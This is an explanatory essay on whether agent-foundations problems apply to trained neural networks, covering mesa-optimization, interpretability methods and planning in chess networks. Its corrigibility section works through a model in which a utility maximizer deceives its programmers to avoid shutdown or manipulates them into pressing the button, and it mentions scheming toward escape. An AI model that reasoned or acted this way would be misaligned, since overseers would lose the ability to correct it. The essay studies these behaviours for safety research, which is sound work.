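# Planning inside trained neural networks as evidence on whether agent-foundations problems dissolve

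## The dispute and the concepts it needs

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that studies how an ideal agent should reason and act, mostly using logic and probability theory. The agent is usually a utility maximizer. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and takes the action with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published much of this work in the 2010s and described several puzzles about such agents that they could not solve.

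Today's AI systems are made differently. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers run the network on examples, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights to reduce it. They design this training process, but they do not write the procedure the finished network uses to turn input into output, and in almost all cases they do not understand that procedure either (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

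Researchers first posed the problems of agent foundations about ideal utility maximizers. Some people think these problems concern the wrong kind of machine, while others answer that training can build a utility maximizer inside a network. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, now offers some evidence, because several research groups report networks that appear to plan. Whether planning in a network would revive the problems depends in large part on which problems are meant and on what "plan" means.

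### Three problems about ideal agents

One problem is how an agent should reason about itself as part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate it with an agent that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five, then taking the ten has probability zero, and the usual formula for the expected value of taking the ten divides zero by zero. They also describe an agent that works by searching for proofs. Given enough time, it proves that the ten would be worth nothing to it and takes the five.

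Another problem is how an agent can trust a successor. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent and whose particular choices it therefore cannot predict. A theorem of logic prevents the agent from simply trusting whatever its own style of reasoning concludes. According to Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the key difficulty is that an agent cannot formally believe that everything it believes is true.

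The last problem is how to make an agent accept correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. A utility maximizer by default has a reason to resist such attempts, because the outcome will usually rate higher under its present utility function if it stays on and keeps the same goal. It has this reason even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

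Giving an agent utility for shutting down can give it a reason to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Suppose the agent gets its ordinary utility if the button stays unpressed and a separate utility for shutting down if it is pressed. In an invented example, ordinary work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If deceiving the programmers would cut the chance of a press to 10% but reduce the value of ordinary work to 9, the agent would expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so a maximizer will deceive them. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, not interfering yields 15. An action that raises the chance of a press to 90% and reduces the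 value of ordinary work to 9 yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent will try to get its own button pressed, perhaps by alarming the programmers.

Soares and colleagues prove the general version of both results. In their simple model, setting the utility of shutdown equal to the highest utility the agent could otherwise achieve removes both incentives. But they knew of no utility function that met all five of their requirements, one of which is that any successor the agent builds must also obey the button. The agent in this model interferes with the button because it predicts higher utility from doing so, rather than because it fears shutdown.

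### The two arguments

The dispute centers on that last point. If the problems come from comparing predicted results, a system that makes no such comparison might not have them. This is called the dissolution argument because, on this view, the problems go away without anyone having solved them.

- **D1.** Researchers derived the problems for agents that choose actions by comparing predicted outcomes according to a utility function.
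- **D2.** Trained networks do not choose their outputs in that way. Training gives them a large stock of learned responses to circumstances, with no internal comparison of outcomes.
- **D3.** A result that rests on an assumption about how a system works gives no reason to expect the same of a system for which the assumption is false.
- **Conclusion.** The problems give no reason for concern about trained networks.

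The optimizer reply accepts that nobody programs a network to maximize utility, and denies that this settles anything.

- **O1.** Whether the problems arise depends on how a system chooses its actions, and it makes no difference whether a programmer or a training process produced the method of choosing.
- **O2.** Training produces networks that themselves search for actions that score well on a learned objective.
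- **O3.** A network that does so resembles the ideal agent closely enough for the problems to arise in it.
- **Conclusion.** The problems return, this time inside the network.

The two sides disagree on the empirical question of whether training produces networks that choose by searching over outcomes (premise D2 for one side and O2 for the other). The basic reason to think it does, given by Demski and Garrabrant, is that any search through a sufficiently rich space of candidates may turn up a candidate that is itself an optimizer, and training is a search through possible settings of the weights. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. They called a trained model of this kind a mesa-optimizer.

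There are intermediate cases between D2 and O2. A network might search on some inputs and react by rote on others, or it might represent a future step without scoring it against anything. Evidence that a network searches would also not establish O3, which is a separate and nontrivial claim. For example, a chess network could compare thousands of lines of play without any of the outcomes it compares involving its programmers or its off switch.

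Two other lines of argument do not depend on the empirical premise. The first, which Bales sets out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, concerns only behaviour. According to this argument, an agent that does not decide by maximizing expected utility is open to a series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss, so we should expect advanced AI systems to act *as if* they maximized expected utility. Almost any internal machinery could produce that behaviour, including an enormous table of stored answers. The presence or absence of search inside a network would therefore neither prove nor refute the claim.

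The other argument concerns systems that do not exist yet. It appears in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue between two invented characters. Simplicia points to a language model that reasons differently depending on the signals she gives it, and asks what law of inference or optimization that violates. Doomimir answers that the model, GPT-4, is not a superintelligence, and that coherent agents have an incentive to prevent their own shutdown because shutdown predictably leads to outcomes with lower utility. Because his claim is about what capable systems will eventually be like, studies of existing networks can bear on it only indirectly, by showing what training already tends to produce.

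### Heuristics, look-ahead, search and planning

Chess gives a clean case for separating four words that people often run together. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, use the following position as their example. It is White's turn, and the only winning move is to put a knight on the square g6, where a black pawn can take it. Black has no other reply. Once the pawn has taken the knight, White's rook slides from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. White has given up a valuable piece for nothing visible on the next turn and has won the game two moves later. ("Move" here means one player's turn, so the rook's move is the third in the line.)

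A *heuristic* is a rule that maps features of the present input to an output without evaluating consequences. A network might have seen many training positions with a knight, a rook and a hemmed-in king in roughly this arrangement, and its weights might have come to favour the knight move whenever the arrangement recurs. Such a network plays the right move without computing anything about the rook's later move, just as a driver can brake at a red light without working out the collision that braking avoids. A cruder heuristic, such as "do not put a knight where a pawn can take it", would get the position wrong, which is part of why sacrifices make good test cases.

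*Look-ahead* means using internal representations of future moves or states to choose the present output. A network looks ahead in this position if it represents the rook's arrival on h4 and that representation helps cause it to choose the knight move now. This definition is fairly undemanding, since it requires only one line of play and doesn't require any part of the network to evaluate that line as good.

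*Search* means generating several candidate actions or plans, evaluating them and selecting one. A network that searches would evaluate the knight sacrifice and alternatives such as the immediate rook move or a quiet retreat, then choose based on those evaluations. In their experiments, Jenner and colleagues examined a single line of play, and they state that they did not test whether the network compares several.

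*Planning* means forming sequences of future actions, evaluating their predicted consequences and acting on the result. In the example, a planner forms the sequence knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4, recognizes that it ends in checkmate, and plays the first move for that reason. Planning requires more than look-ahead because it includes evaluation. Planning and search can each occur without the other. A system that only scores the board after each of its possible next moves is searching without forming a sequence. A player who works out one sequence, sees that it wins and stops there has planned without comparing alternatives.

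The ideal agent's method of choosing fits on one line:

a* = argmax over a of U(f(s, a))

Here s is the present state and a is an available action. The function f predicts the outcome of taking action a in state s, and U scores that outcome. "Argmax" returns the action with the highest score, a*. In the chess position, s is the board, a is one of White's legal moves, f gives the position that results after both sides have played on, and U ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. For a planner, a is a whole sequence of moves. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent averages U over the possible outcomes, as the agent in the shutdown model did to get 6 and 8.3.

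A heuristic has the form a = h(s). It doesn't predict, score or compare outcomes, so it has no f, no U and no argmax over outcomes. It may still agree with the full formula on every position anyone has tried. The two would differ if the aim of the game became to lose. A system built on the formula could keep f, reverse U and play the new game competently at once, whereas a heuristic would keep sacrificing the knight until further training changed its behavior. Look-ahead provides something like f for at least one action, but it doesn't establish whether the network also has a U or applies U to more than one candidate.

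Two things can look like this formula without being evidence for it. The first is a final step in which a program takes the highest-scoring output. Many networks end by scoring every possible output, including the one in Leela Chess Zero, the chess engine that Jenner and colleagues studied, which computes a number for each possible move and converts the numbers into probabilities. Taking the highest is an argmax, but heuristics alone might have produced the scores, without any prediction of outcomes. The second is search that programmers have added outside the network. The complete Leela engine runs an explicit tree search that calls the network repeatedly, but only what happens inside the network bears on whether training has produced an optimizer. Jenner and colleagues removed that search and examined the network alone, on a single forward pass (one run from input to output).

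### How researchers look inside a network

During a forward pass, a network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Leela has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares at each of its 15 layers, so a researcher can examine the activations for a single square, such as h4, halfway through the computation. Studies of planning repeatedly use four methods. Three of them change the activations, and the fourth only reads them.

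*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run and measures how the output changes. In the chess case, the researcher makes a corrupted copy of the original position with a small change, such as an added or missing piece, that spoils the sacrifice. The network runs on both positions. It then runs on the original again, but at one chosen place, say the square h4 in one layer, the researcher inserts the activation from the corrupted run. If the network now gives the knight move a lower probability, the choice depended on information in the original activation at that place.

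Patching can detect only information that differs between the two runs. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, patching between "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is" can locate where a language model stores the country, but not how it determines that the answer should be a city, because that is the same in both sentences. The results therefore depend heavily on how the input is altered. Jenner and colleagues picked alterations that had a large effect on Leela's choice of move and a small effect on a weaker network's, reasoning that such changes would affect look-ahead but mostly not shallow heuristics. This is a sensible filter, but it assumes that whatever the stronger network has and the weaker one lacks is likely to be look-ahead rather than better heuristics.

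*Ablation* removes a component or sets it to zero to see what depends on it. It can show that a component is necessary for a given behaviour. But it also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so performance may suffer for reasons unrelated to the component's normal function. Researchers therefore compare the damage with that from ablating similar components. If blocking the flow of information out of h4 ruins the choice of move, and doing the same at a random square hardly affects it, general disruption is a poor explanation for the damage.

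*Steering* adds a vector (a list of numbers, one for each activation) to the network's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Suppose a researcher finds a vector that seems to stand for "rook to h4", adds it in a position where the network was undecided, and sees the network switch to the knight sacrifice. This would show that adding the vector is enough to change the network's choice. It would be weaker evidence about how the network chooses without steering, because a strong enough push may work through mechanisms the network seldom uses.

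All three interventions need a measure of how much the output has changed, and for chess moves the usual one is the change in log-odds. If the network gives a move probability p, the move's odds are p/(1 − p) and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When Jenner and colleagues patched the landing square of the third move at the network's tenth layer, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average. A move that starts at 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. After a fall of 1.88, its log-odds are −1.88, its odds are e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153, and its probability is 0.153/1.153, or about 13%.

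The same fall takes a move from 90% to about 58%, but from 99% only to about 94%. A given shift in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the move's starting probability, so shifts can be averaged across positions where that probability differed. Even a large fall may not change the move the network plays.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether Leela represents the rook's later move, a researcher collects many positions, labels each with the square on which the third move lands, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations in some layer. If the probe does well on positions it has not seen, those activations contain the information, though the method can find only what the researcher thought to label.

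A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. One reason is that the probe may compute the answer itself. The board determines the best line of play, so a probe that was itself a chess engine would predict the rook's move perfectly from the raw input, before the network had computed anything. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple. They also train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, to measure how accurate the probe can be without anything the network learned.

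A simple probe that passes this check still establishes only a correlation. The network may encode where every rook can go for purposes unrelated to the sacrifice, and in winning positions of this type, the rook's ability to reach h4 may happen to coincide with the third move. The probe would then succeed even though no later layer used the rook's move to choose the knight's. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and testing those hypotheses by other means, such as causal intervention. In the chess example, that means changing the network's activations at h4 and checking whether it still chooses the knight sacrifice.

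## The case that trained networks are not optimizers and the problems dissolve

The best arguments for premise D2, that trained networks do not choose by comparing outcomes, come from work that is mostly about other questions. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue that AI systems are unlikely to scheme, which means feigning good behaviour while planning to escape and gain power. They deny that trained networks have anything like the utility function that guides the ideal agent in the problems of self-reference, successors and shutdown buttons, though they do not discuss those problems.

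### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Belrose and Pope criticize a picture that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith finds in some discussions of scheming. In this picture, a model has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", which immediately starts working towards any new goal placed in the slot. In the formula for the ideal agent, U would be the goal in the slot, and the prediction of outcomes and the argmax would make up the engine.

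They call the view that goals are fundamental in this way *goal realism*. They instead hold *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. A network learns many heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and people may or may not find it convenient to describe the result as pursuing a goal. On this view, "Leela wants to win" is shorthand for "Leela plays good moves in a great many positions", and does not name a part that someone could find in the weights.

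Belrose and Pope use the philosopher Jerry Fodor as an example of where realism about goals leads. A frog snaps at flies, which in its surroundings are usually also small black dots. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about whether the frog was after flies or small black dots, and he attacked the theory of natural selection because selection could not settle it. Belrose and Pope side with another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, who denies that the frog has an inner goal with such exact content. They also point out that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, which they take as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals.

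This philosophical argument does not establish D2. Two chess programs could play the same move in every position, one by searching and the other by looking it up in an enormous table. A reductionist would ascribe the same goal to both, but only the program that searches compares outcomes. So someone can reject exact inner goals and still expect to find search in a trained network.

The argument from efficiency is more useful here, because it concerns what training produces. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. Belrose and Pope quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who explains that a system whose goal can be swapped at will must keep information that is useless for its present goal but might serve another, and must pass up shortcuts that work only for the present goal. If a chess network is trained only to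 win, training doesn't favor keeping knowledge that matters only for losing quickly.

This is a good argument against a slot that accepts any goal, but a weaker one against a slot that accepts only a limited range of goals. A language model has to follow thousands of different instructions, so training would favor some ability to change aims while keeping the same skills.

Belrose and Pope also briefly mention that modern deep networks are ensembles of shallower ones, and that this would make the chains of if-then reasoning needed for scheming hard to implement. If so, a search that needs many sequential steps should also be hard to implement, though they do not draw that conclusion.

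Demski and Garrabrant expected optimizers because a search through a rich enough space may turn one up. Carlsmith goes further in his counting argument, inferring that training will probably produce a schemer because many different goals would lead a model to scheme and few would not. Belrose and Pope's main argument is a parody of this inference. They consider a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. An astronomical number of functions get those 992 right, and almost all of them fail on the rest. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but in practice such networks generalize. Likewise, the existence of optimizers among the possible settings of the weights does not by itself make training likely to find one.

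One commenter on the essay replied that the count should cover settings of the weights, and that simpler functions correspond to more settings. Counting that way, we would expect networks to generalize. The correction could also support the view that trained networks are optimizers, since a short rule like "try the moves, score the results, take the best" can replace many stored responses.

### Why an inner search might not matter

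Belrose and Pope also argue that even if a network did search for outputs that score well on an explicit objective, it could still not pursue that objective in any worrying sense. Their example is a system for planning hospital operations. A language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates the odds that each would lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest odds.

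This system searches, and its objective is easy to locate. But "minimize the odds of a lawsuit" describes its behaviour poorly, because that behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. If one proposal in a million involves blackmailing patients into silence, a batch of 100 will include such a plan only about 0.01% of the time, however well the classifier would score it. Belrose and Pope therefore compare the inner objective to an adjustment of the language model's existing tendencies.

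Ten million proposals will almost certainly include a blackmail plan, but the classifier's scores determine which plan is chosen. Belrose and Pope expect the highest-scoring plans to be silly rather than cunning. The classifier learned from historical plans, in which mentions of checking and cleaning might correlate with safety, so the winning plan might have staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason why a plan to hack the hospital's server would score highest, because other plans would better match the simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in the data.

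If they are right, premise O2 could be true of a network while O3 was false. But this depends on the scorer judging consequences poorly. A scorer that could accurately predict lawsuits from a detailed understanding of hospitals and courts might well rate some devious plans highly. And a hospital that never operates has still failed its patients, because the system pushed a flawed objective to an extreme. Belrose and Pope claim only that this failure would not look like scheming.

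### Direct and amortised optimization

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes more precisely between comparing outcomes and responding from training. A *direct* optimizer works out the best response to a situation when it meets it. An *amortised* optimizer learns from a collection of situations and good responses, then maps each new situation straight to a response. Learning takes a lot of computation but each later use takes little, so the initial computation is spread, or amortised, over all the uses.

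Millidge writes his formulas for a problem in statistics, and a commenter on the essay suggested restating them for a system that simply produces outputs. In the notation of the chess example they become:

Direct: a* = argmax over a of U(f(s, a))

Amortised: a = h(s; φ*), where φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(a′, h(s; φ)) over all examples (s, a′) in D

The direct formula describes the ideal agent. In the amortised formula, D is the set of examples, each pairing a situation s with a good response a′. The function h is the network, φ is its weights, and L measures how far the network's response is from a′. "Argmin" returns the weights with the lowest average error.

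Both formulas contain an optimization. The direct optimizer compares actions every time it acts, which requires U. For the amortised optimizer, the optimization happens during training, which compares settings of the weights, and the trained network just computes h. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, there is usually no ready-made list of good responses, so training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. The finished network then tends to repeat and generalize those actions. It need not represent reward at all, so a network trained to maximize reward does not necessarily choose actions by how much reward they will bring.

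A full search takes much more computation than a forward pass. With 30 legal moves a turn, a full search three turns deep covers 27,000 lines of play, and one six turns deep covers 729 million. A forward pass takes the same number of steps in every position.

The two kinds of optimizer also improve differently. A direct optimizer with unlimited computing power finds the best possible solution, while an amortised one gets ever better at modelling the solutions in its data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The data contains no such textbook, only people's speculation about what one might say, so a better model of the data produces better imitations of that speculation. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, whereas an amortised one should mostly stay close to what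 it learned, and the main danger is that it generalizes badly.

Millidge says that "classical" alignment work concentrates on direct optimizers, and that the problem looks very different for amortised ones, where the choice of training data matters as well as the choice of reward. This comes close to D1 and D3. He does not assert D2 without qualification. He expects general AI to combine the two kinds, relying mostly on amortised optimization, but says he is highly uncertain about this. The Go program AlphaGo is already such a hybrid, using a trained network to guide an explicit tree search. People also seem to be hybrids, acting from habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and hard.

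D2 does not follow from the amortised formula, which describes how training chose the weights but puts no limit on what h does internally. The best way to match a strong player's moves may be to search for them, in which case training would have built a direct optimizer inside an amortised one, which is what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Millidge raises this possibility himself, but doubts that a powerful mesa-optimizer would easily form within a single forward pass, which has a fixed length, no loops and no support for the branching that tree search requires.

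A commenter on the essay thought this overconfident, because nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs and the range of possible feed-forward networks is very large. The objection seems right but incomplete. A network of fixed depth could score several candidate moves in parallel, so the architecture limits how deep a search can go more than it rules search out. A language model can also get around this limit because it reads its own earlier output, so an optimizer could form across many forward passes. Millidge notes that a scratchpad makes this easier, and models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering now routinely use one. His architectural argument therefore supports D2 much better for a single forward pass than for a system that runs many.

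### The objection to coherence arguments

Bales sets out a coherence argument that advanced systems should act as if they maximized expected utility. If the argument holds, what happens inside a network is irrelevant. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made an influential objection to arguments of this kind.

Any behaviour at all is consistent with maximizing some utility function. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, the function only has to rate what the agent actually did above every other possible history. Take a chess program that always plays whichever legal move comes first in alphabetical order, and define

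U(history) = 1 if the program played the alphabetically first move on every turn, and 0 otherwise.

The program maximizes U perfectly while losing nearly all its games. This does not imply that it will resist being switched off so that it can go on playing alphabetical moves, because U is defined to fit the program's behaviour. If the program ignores the off switch, U has its maximum value for histories in which someone switches it off partway through.

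The shutdown problem requires a utility function that scores how the world turns out, such as by how many games the program wins. An agent with that function has a reason to care whether it keeps running. Coherence theorems require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, but those preferences can be about something other than the state of the world, such as the agent's own moves.

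*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence still pushes systems in that direction. She lists Richard Ngo as agreeing with Shah and Eric Drexler as making a related argument.

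A push of this kind is plausible when training grades a system on later results, because a system that wastes effort going in circles will get poor grades. The theorems don't establish this, however, because it depends on how developers train systems. Shah's objection blocks an attempt to show, without looking inside capable networks, that they must resemble the ideal agent in the ways that matter, but it gives no evidence that networks lack search.

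### A strong and a moderate form

None of these writers should be read as making the whole dissolution argument. Belrose and Pope dispute the case for scheming, Millidge expects a hybrid, and Shah disputes what certain theorems imply. But their arguments can support two versions of it.

Under the *strong form*, D2 stands unchanged and training never produces internal search. Belrose and Pope's discussion of context-dependent heuristics fits this form, although their hospital example is meant for readers who do expect search. Under the *moderate form*, training produces search only locally, where a task requires it, and without a general objective. Millidge's view is closer to the moderate form.

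The moderate form must replace D2 with the weaker premise that when trained networks compare outcomes, they do so within a particular task and by a criterion that applies only to that task. It also requires the claim that such a narrow criterion is not enough for the problems of agent foundations to arise. The strong form does not require that claim, but research is more likely to refute it.

| What researchers can examine | Strong form predicts | Moderate form predicts |
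|---|---|---|
| Representations of future moves | None, or none that affect the present choice | Some that affect the choice, in tasks that reward foresight |
| Comparison of several candidates | Never | Sometimes, in the same tasks |
| A criterion for good outcomes | Nothing to find | One tied to its task and hard to change without damaging the search |
| Several tasks in one network | Separate collections of heuristics | Separate procedures, with no shared ranking of outcomes |
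| Unfamiliar situations | Performance drops as familiar patterns disappear | Search carries over to new cases of the same task but not to other tasks |

Look-ahead along a single line of play would count against the strong form, because a network made only of heuristics has no obvious use for a representation of later moves. It would not strictly refute the strong form, since a network can represent one future without comparing it with anything. In experiments on networks trained on arithmetic and on the board game Othello, researchers reported many narrow rules, which fits the strong form better.

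The strong form of the claim is that trained networks never search internally, so a single clear case of internal search would refute it, but no number of failed attempts to find one could prove it.

The moderate form is harder to refute. Its defenders can call almost any search in a board game local, and a network trained only on chess has no second task on which researchers could test for a general objective. A single component that ranks outcomes across unrelated tasks and guides the choice in each would be strong evidence against the moderate form. For example, researchers might alter such a component in a language model and find that the model's chess, programming and travel advice all began to competently serve the same new goal.

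## The case that training produces optimizers

Premise O2 is that training produces networks which search for actions that score well on a learned objective. Most of the argument for it goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They asked what would make training likely to produce such a network, but did not claim to have found one, and expected them mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

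### The training objective and the learned objective

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that runs an internal search guided by an objective represented within the system, so behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether a system qualifies. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but does not qualify, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search.

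Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer*, and they call its criterion, such as average reward, the *base objective*. The criterion by which a mesa-optimizer chooses its outputs is its *mesa-objective*. In simplified form:

θ* = argmax over θ of O_base(π_θ), where π_θ = argmax over π of O_mesa(π; θ)

Training scores the policy π_θ, the rule for choosing actions that a network with weights θ produces through its own search. It does not score the mesa-objective O_mesa directly, so any mesa-objective that leads to the same actions during training does equally well. For example, if a network learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the network might head competently for the furniture.

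An observer can always describe a system's behaviour as if it served some objective, just as the previous section's chess program "maximized" alphabetical moves. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective and distinguish it from the mesa-objective, which the network actually uses to choose what to do, so researchers can test O2 by looking inside networks. They acknowledge in a footnote that they assume a system which searches will have a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

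### Why training might favour search

The argument begins with tasks too varied for a network to store every response. In chess, training cannot settle the right move for every position in advance, but a network that searches can look for a good move in whatever position it faces. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, because simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of this. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options that remain. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching each time it runs, and the rest on tuning the network's responses directly. If there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, training must divide the tuning among all N, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever one it meets. The best split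 is

x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

As an invented example, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², which gives x* = N/2. With 10 kinds of situation (N = 10), the network does 5 bits of search and training adds 997.5 bits of tuning to each situation. With 200 kinds (N = 200), x* is 100, so all of the optimization from training goes into building the search. Each situation then gets 100 bits, compared with 50 if training had only tuned responses.

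The model's weak point is its assumption that the situations have nothing in common. A chess heuristic such as "move the king to safety early" is useful in millions of positions, so training doesn't have to divide its effort among them all. The model also assumes that the effort needed to build a search hardly depends on N, and that training finds the best split. Its inventors admit to "many questionable simplifying assumptions". Variety does favour something that generalizes, but broad heuristics also generalize to some extent.

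The next step is meant to explain why training would produce search rather than a large stock of such heuristics. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space to write down than a general method for solving mazes. If training favours short algorithms, it might produce the general method even when the network is trained on only one maze. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher writing as johnswentworth (2022), argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that training would favour compact policies because they leave more weights free to vary, so they correspond to more settings of the weights. The commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gives much the same reason.

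Ivan Vendrov objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that common training methods favour small weights, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. Another commenter had unfinished mathematics suggesting that the two might be nearly equivalent. Even if training favours short descriptions, short algorithms can be slow. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training, and a network with a fixed number of layers has a hard limit on running time.

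Hubinger and colleagues think larger networks are more likely to become optimizers because a network needs enough capacity to represent a search. A network with spare capacity can also store more heuristics, but they argue that training gets as much performance as it can from the available capacity, which favours compact policies at any given size. This holds only if the task is demanding enough to fill the network, so capacity predicts little without some measure of how much the task requires.

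Finally, training has to be able to reach a network that searches. It changes the weights in small steps that each tend to improve performance, and part of a search algorithm may not improve performance at all. If every path to a searching network passes through worse networks, training may never find it, however well it would perform. This is less of an obstacle when the parts are useful separately. For example, a chess network benefits from evaluating the current position even before it can predict later ones.

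A network should be more likely to learn search if its memory carries over from one step to the next, because it then has more time to finish a search. This makes recurrent networks, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, better candidates than networks that run once. A search that programmers have built around the network should make learned search less likely, because it reduces the need for another search inside. This argument applies to Leela, whose network normally runs inside a tree search.

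Training on human behaviour might also produce optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network which predicts people has to reason about how they pursue goals, and could reuse the same mechanisms to choose its own outputs. This is possible, but a network can predict a chess player's moves without having the goal of helping that player win.

These steps make inner search plausible for some combinations of task and network, but they don't make it the default. Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks of the time were probably collections of highly tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. But they guessed that a simple network that learned to play chess well without an external search would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally.

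### A search procedure with a replaceable goal

Belrose and Pope objected to a goal slot on the grounds that there is no reason for a network trained for one goal to keep the ability to pursue others. The best answer, from Wentworth's post, is that search works by breaking a problem into smaller problems, each with its own goal.

He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. A program finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can search for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, then use the same procedure to get from Sacramento to Seattle, instead of listing and grading whole routes. A network that works this way has to be able to change the goal it feeds into its search, even if its final goal never changes. One procedure with a replaceable goal also takes less space than a separate procedure for every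 subgoal.

Efficient search needs heuristics, and if those are specific to one goal, the search procedure is not really reusable. Wentworth argues that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, finding a free slot first helps someone with a crowded calendar plan either a shopping trip or a workout. General methods can also generate heuristics. One such method is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and solve what is left. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line is a useful guide to which corridor to try first, whichever exit you want to reach.

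In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes to use this structure. Researchers would find the search procedure inside an AI, find the AI's internal concept of whatever they want it to aim for, and set that concept as the search's target. This would require a search that can be retargeted and internal concepts that match what people mean. Choosing a good target would still be a problem. He suggests that a system without such a search may not be that dangerous, which is close to what defenders of the dissolution argument believe.

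Critics in the comments doubted that efficient systems would be so adaptable. One pointed to Stockfish, a chess engine whose explicit tree search relies on heuristics specialized for winning. If its goal were changed to maximizing its number of pawns, it could keep the tree search but would lose most of what makes it fast. Another argued that a network that can compare only ten plans, or even a million, depends mostly on how it generates them, so changing the criterion for choosing among them might have little effect. Wentworth replied that he meant a procedure that generates its own heuristics and calls itself on subproblems, and that only the "outermost call" needs a new target. The second critic accepted that a trained network could have this structure, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

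The critics seem to have the stronger argument for a network trained on a single game. Subgoals make it useful for such a network to aim its search at different squares or pieces, but it could still choose those subgoals using a mass of heuristics about winning. Finding a reusable search would then not show that the network has a final goal that anyone could swap out. The recursive argument also depends on architecture. Vendrov noted that it applies to recurrent networks, which can run the same weights again on a subproblem. Within a single forward pass, an ordinary transformer (the architecture behind most language models) would need a separate copy of the search at each stage, which removes much of the saving in space.

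### What the world-model theorem proves

The arguments so far are informal, but a theorem partly establishes O2 by proving that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a predictive model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal, sees the state of its environment and chooses an action. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the drill", or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, so δ limits how far the agent may fall short of an ideal one.

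The environment has to meet several conditions. It has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent has at least two actions and can observe the state fully. The agent also acts deterministically. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that anyone who can query the agent's choices can compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

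|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle sequences of 101 subgoals reveals P to within about 0.075. With 10,001 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.0075.

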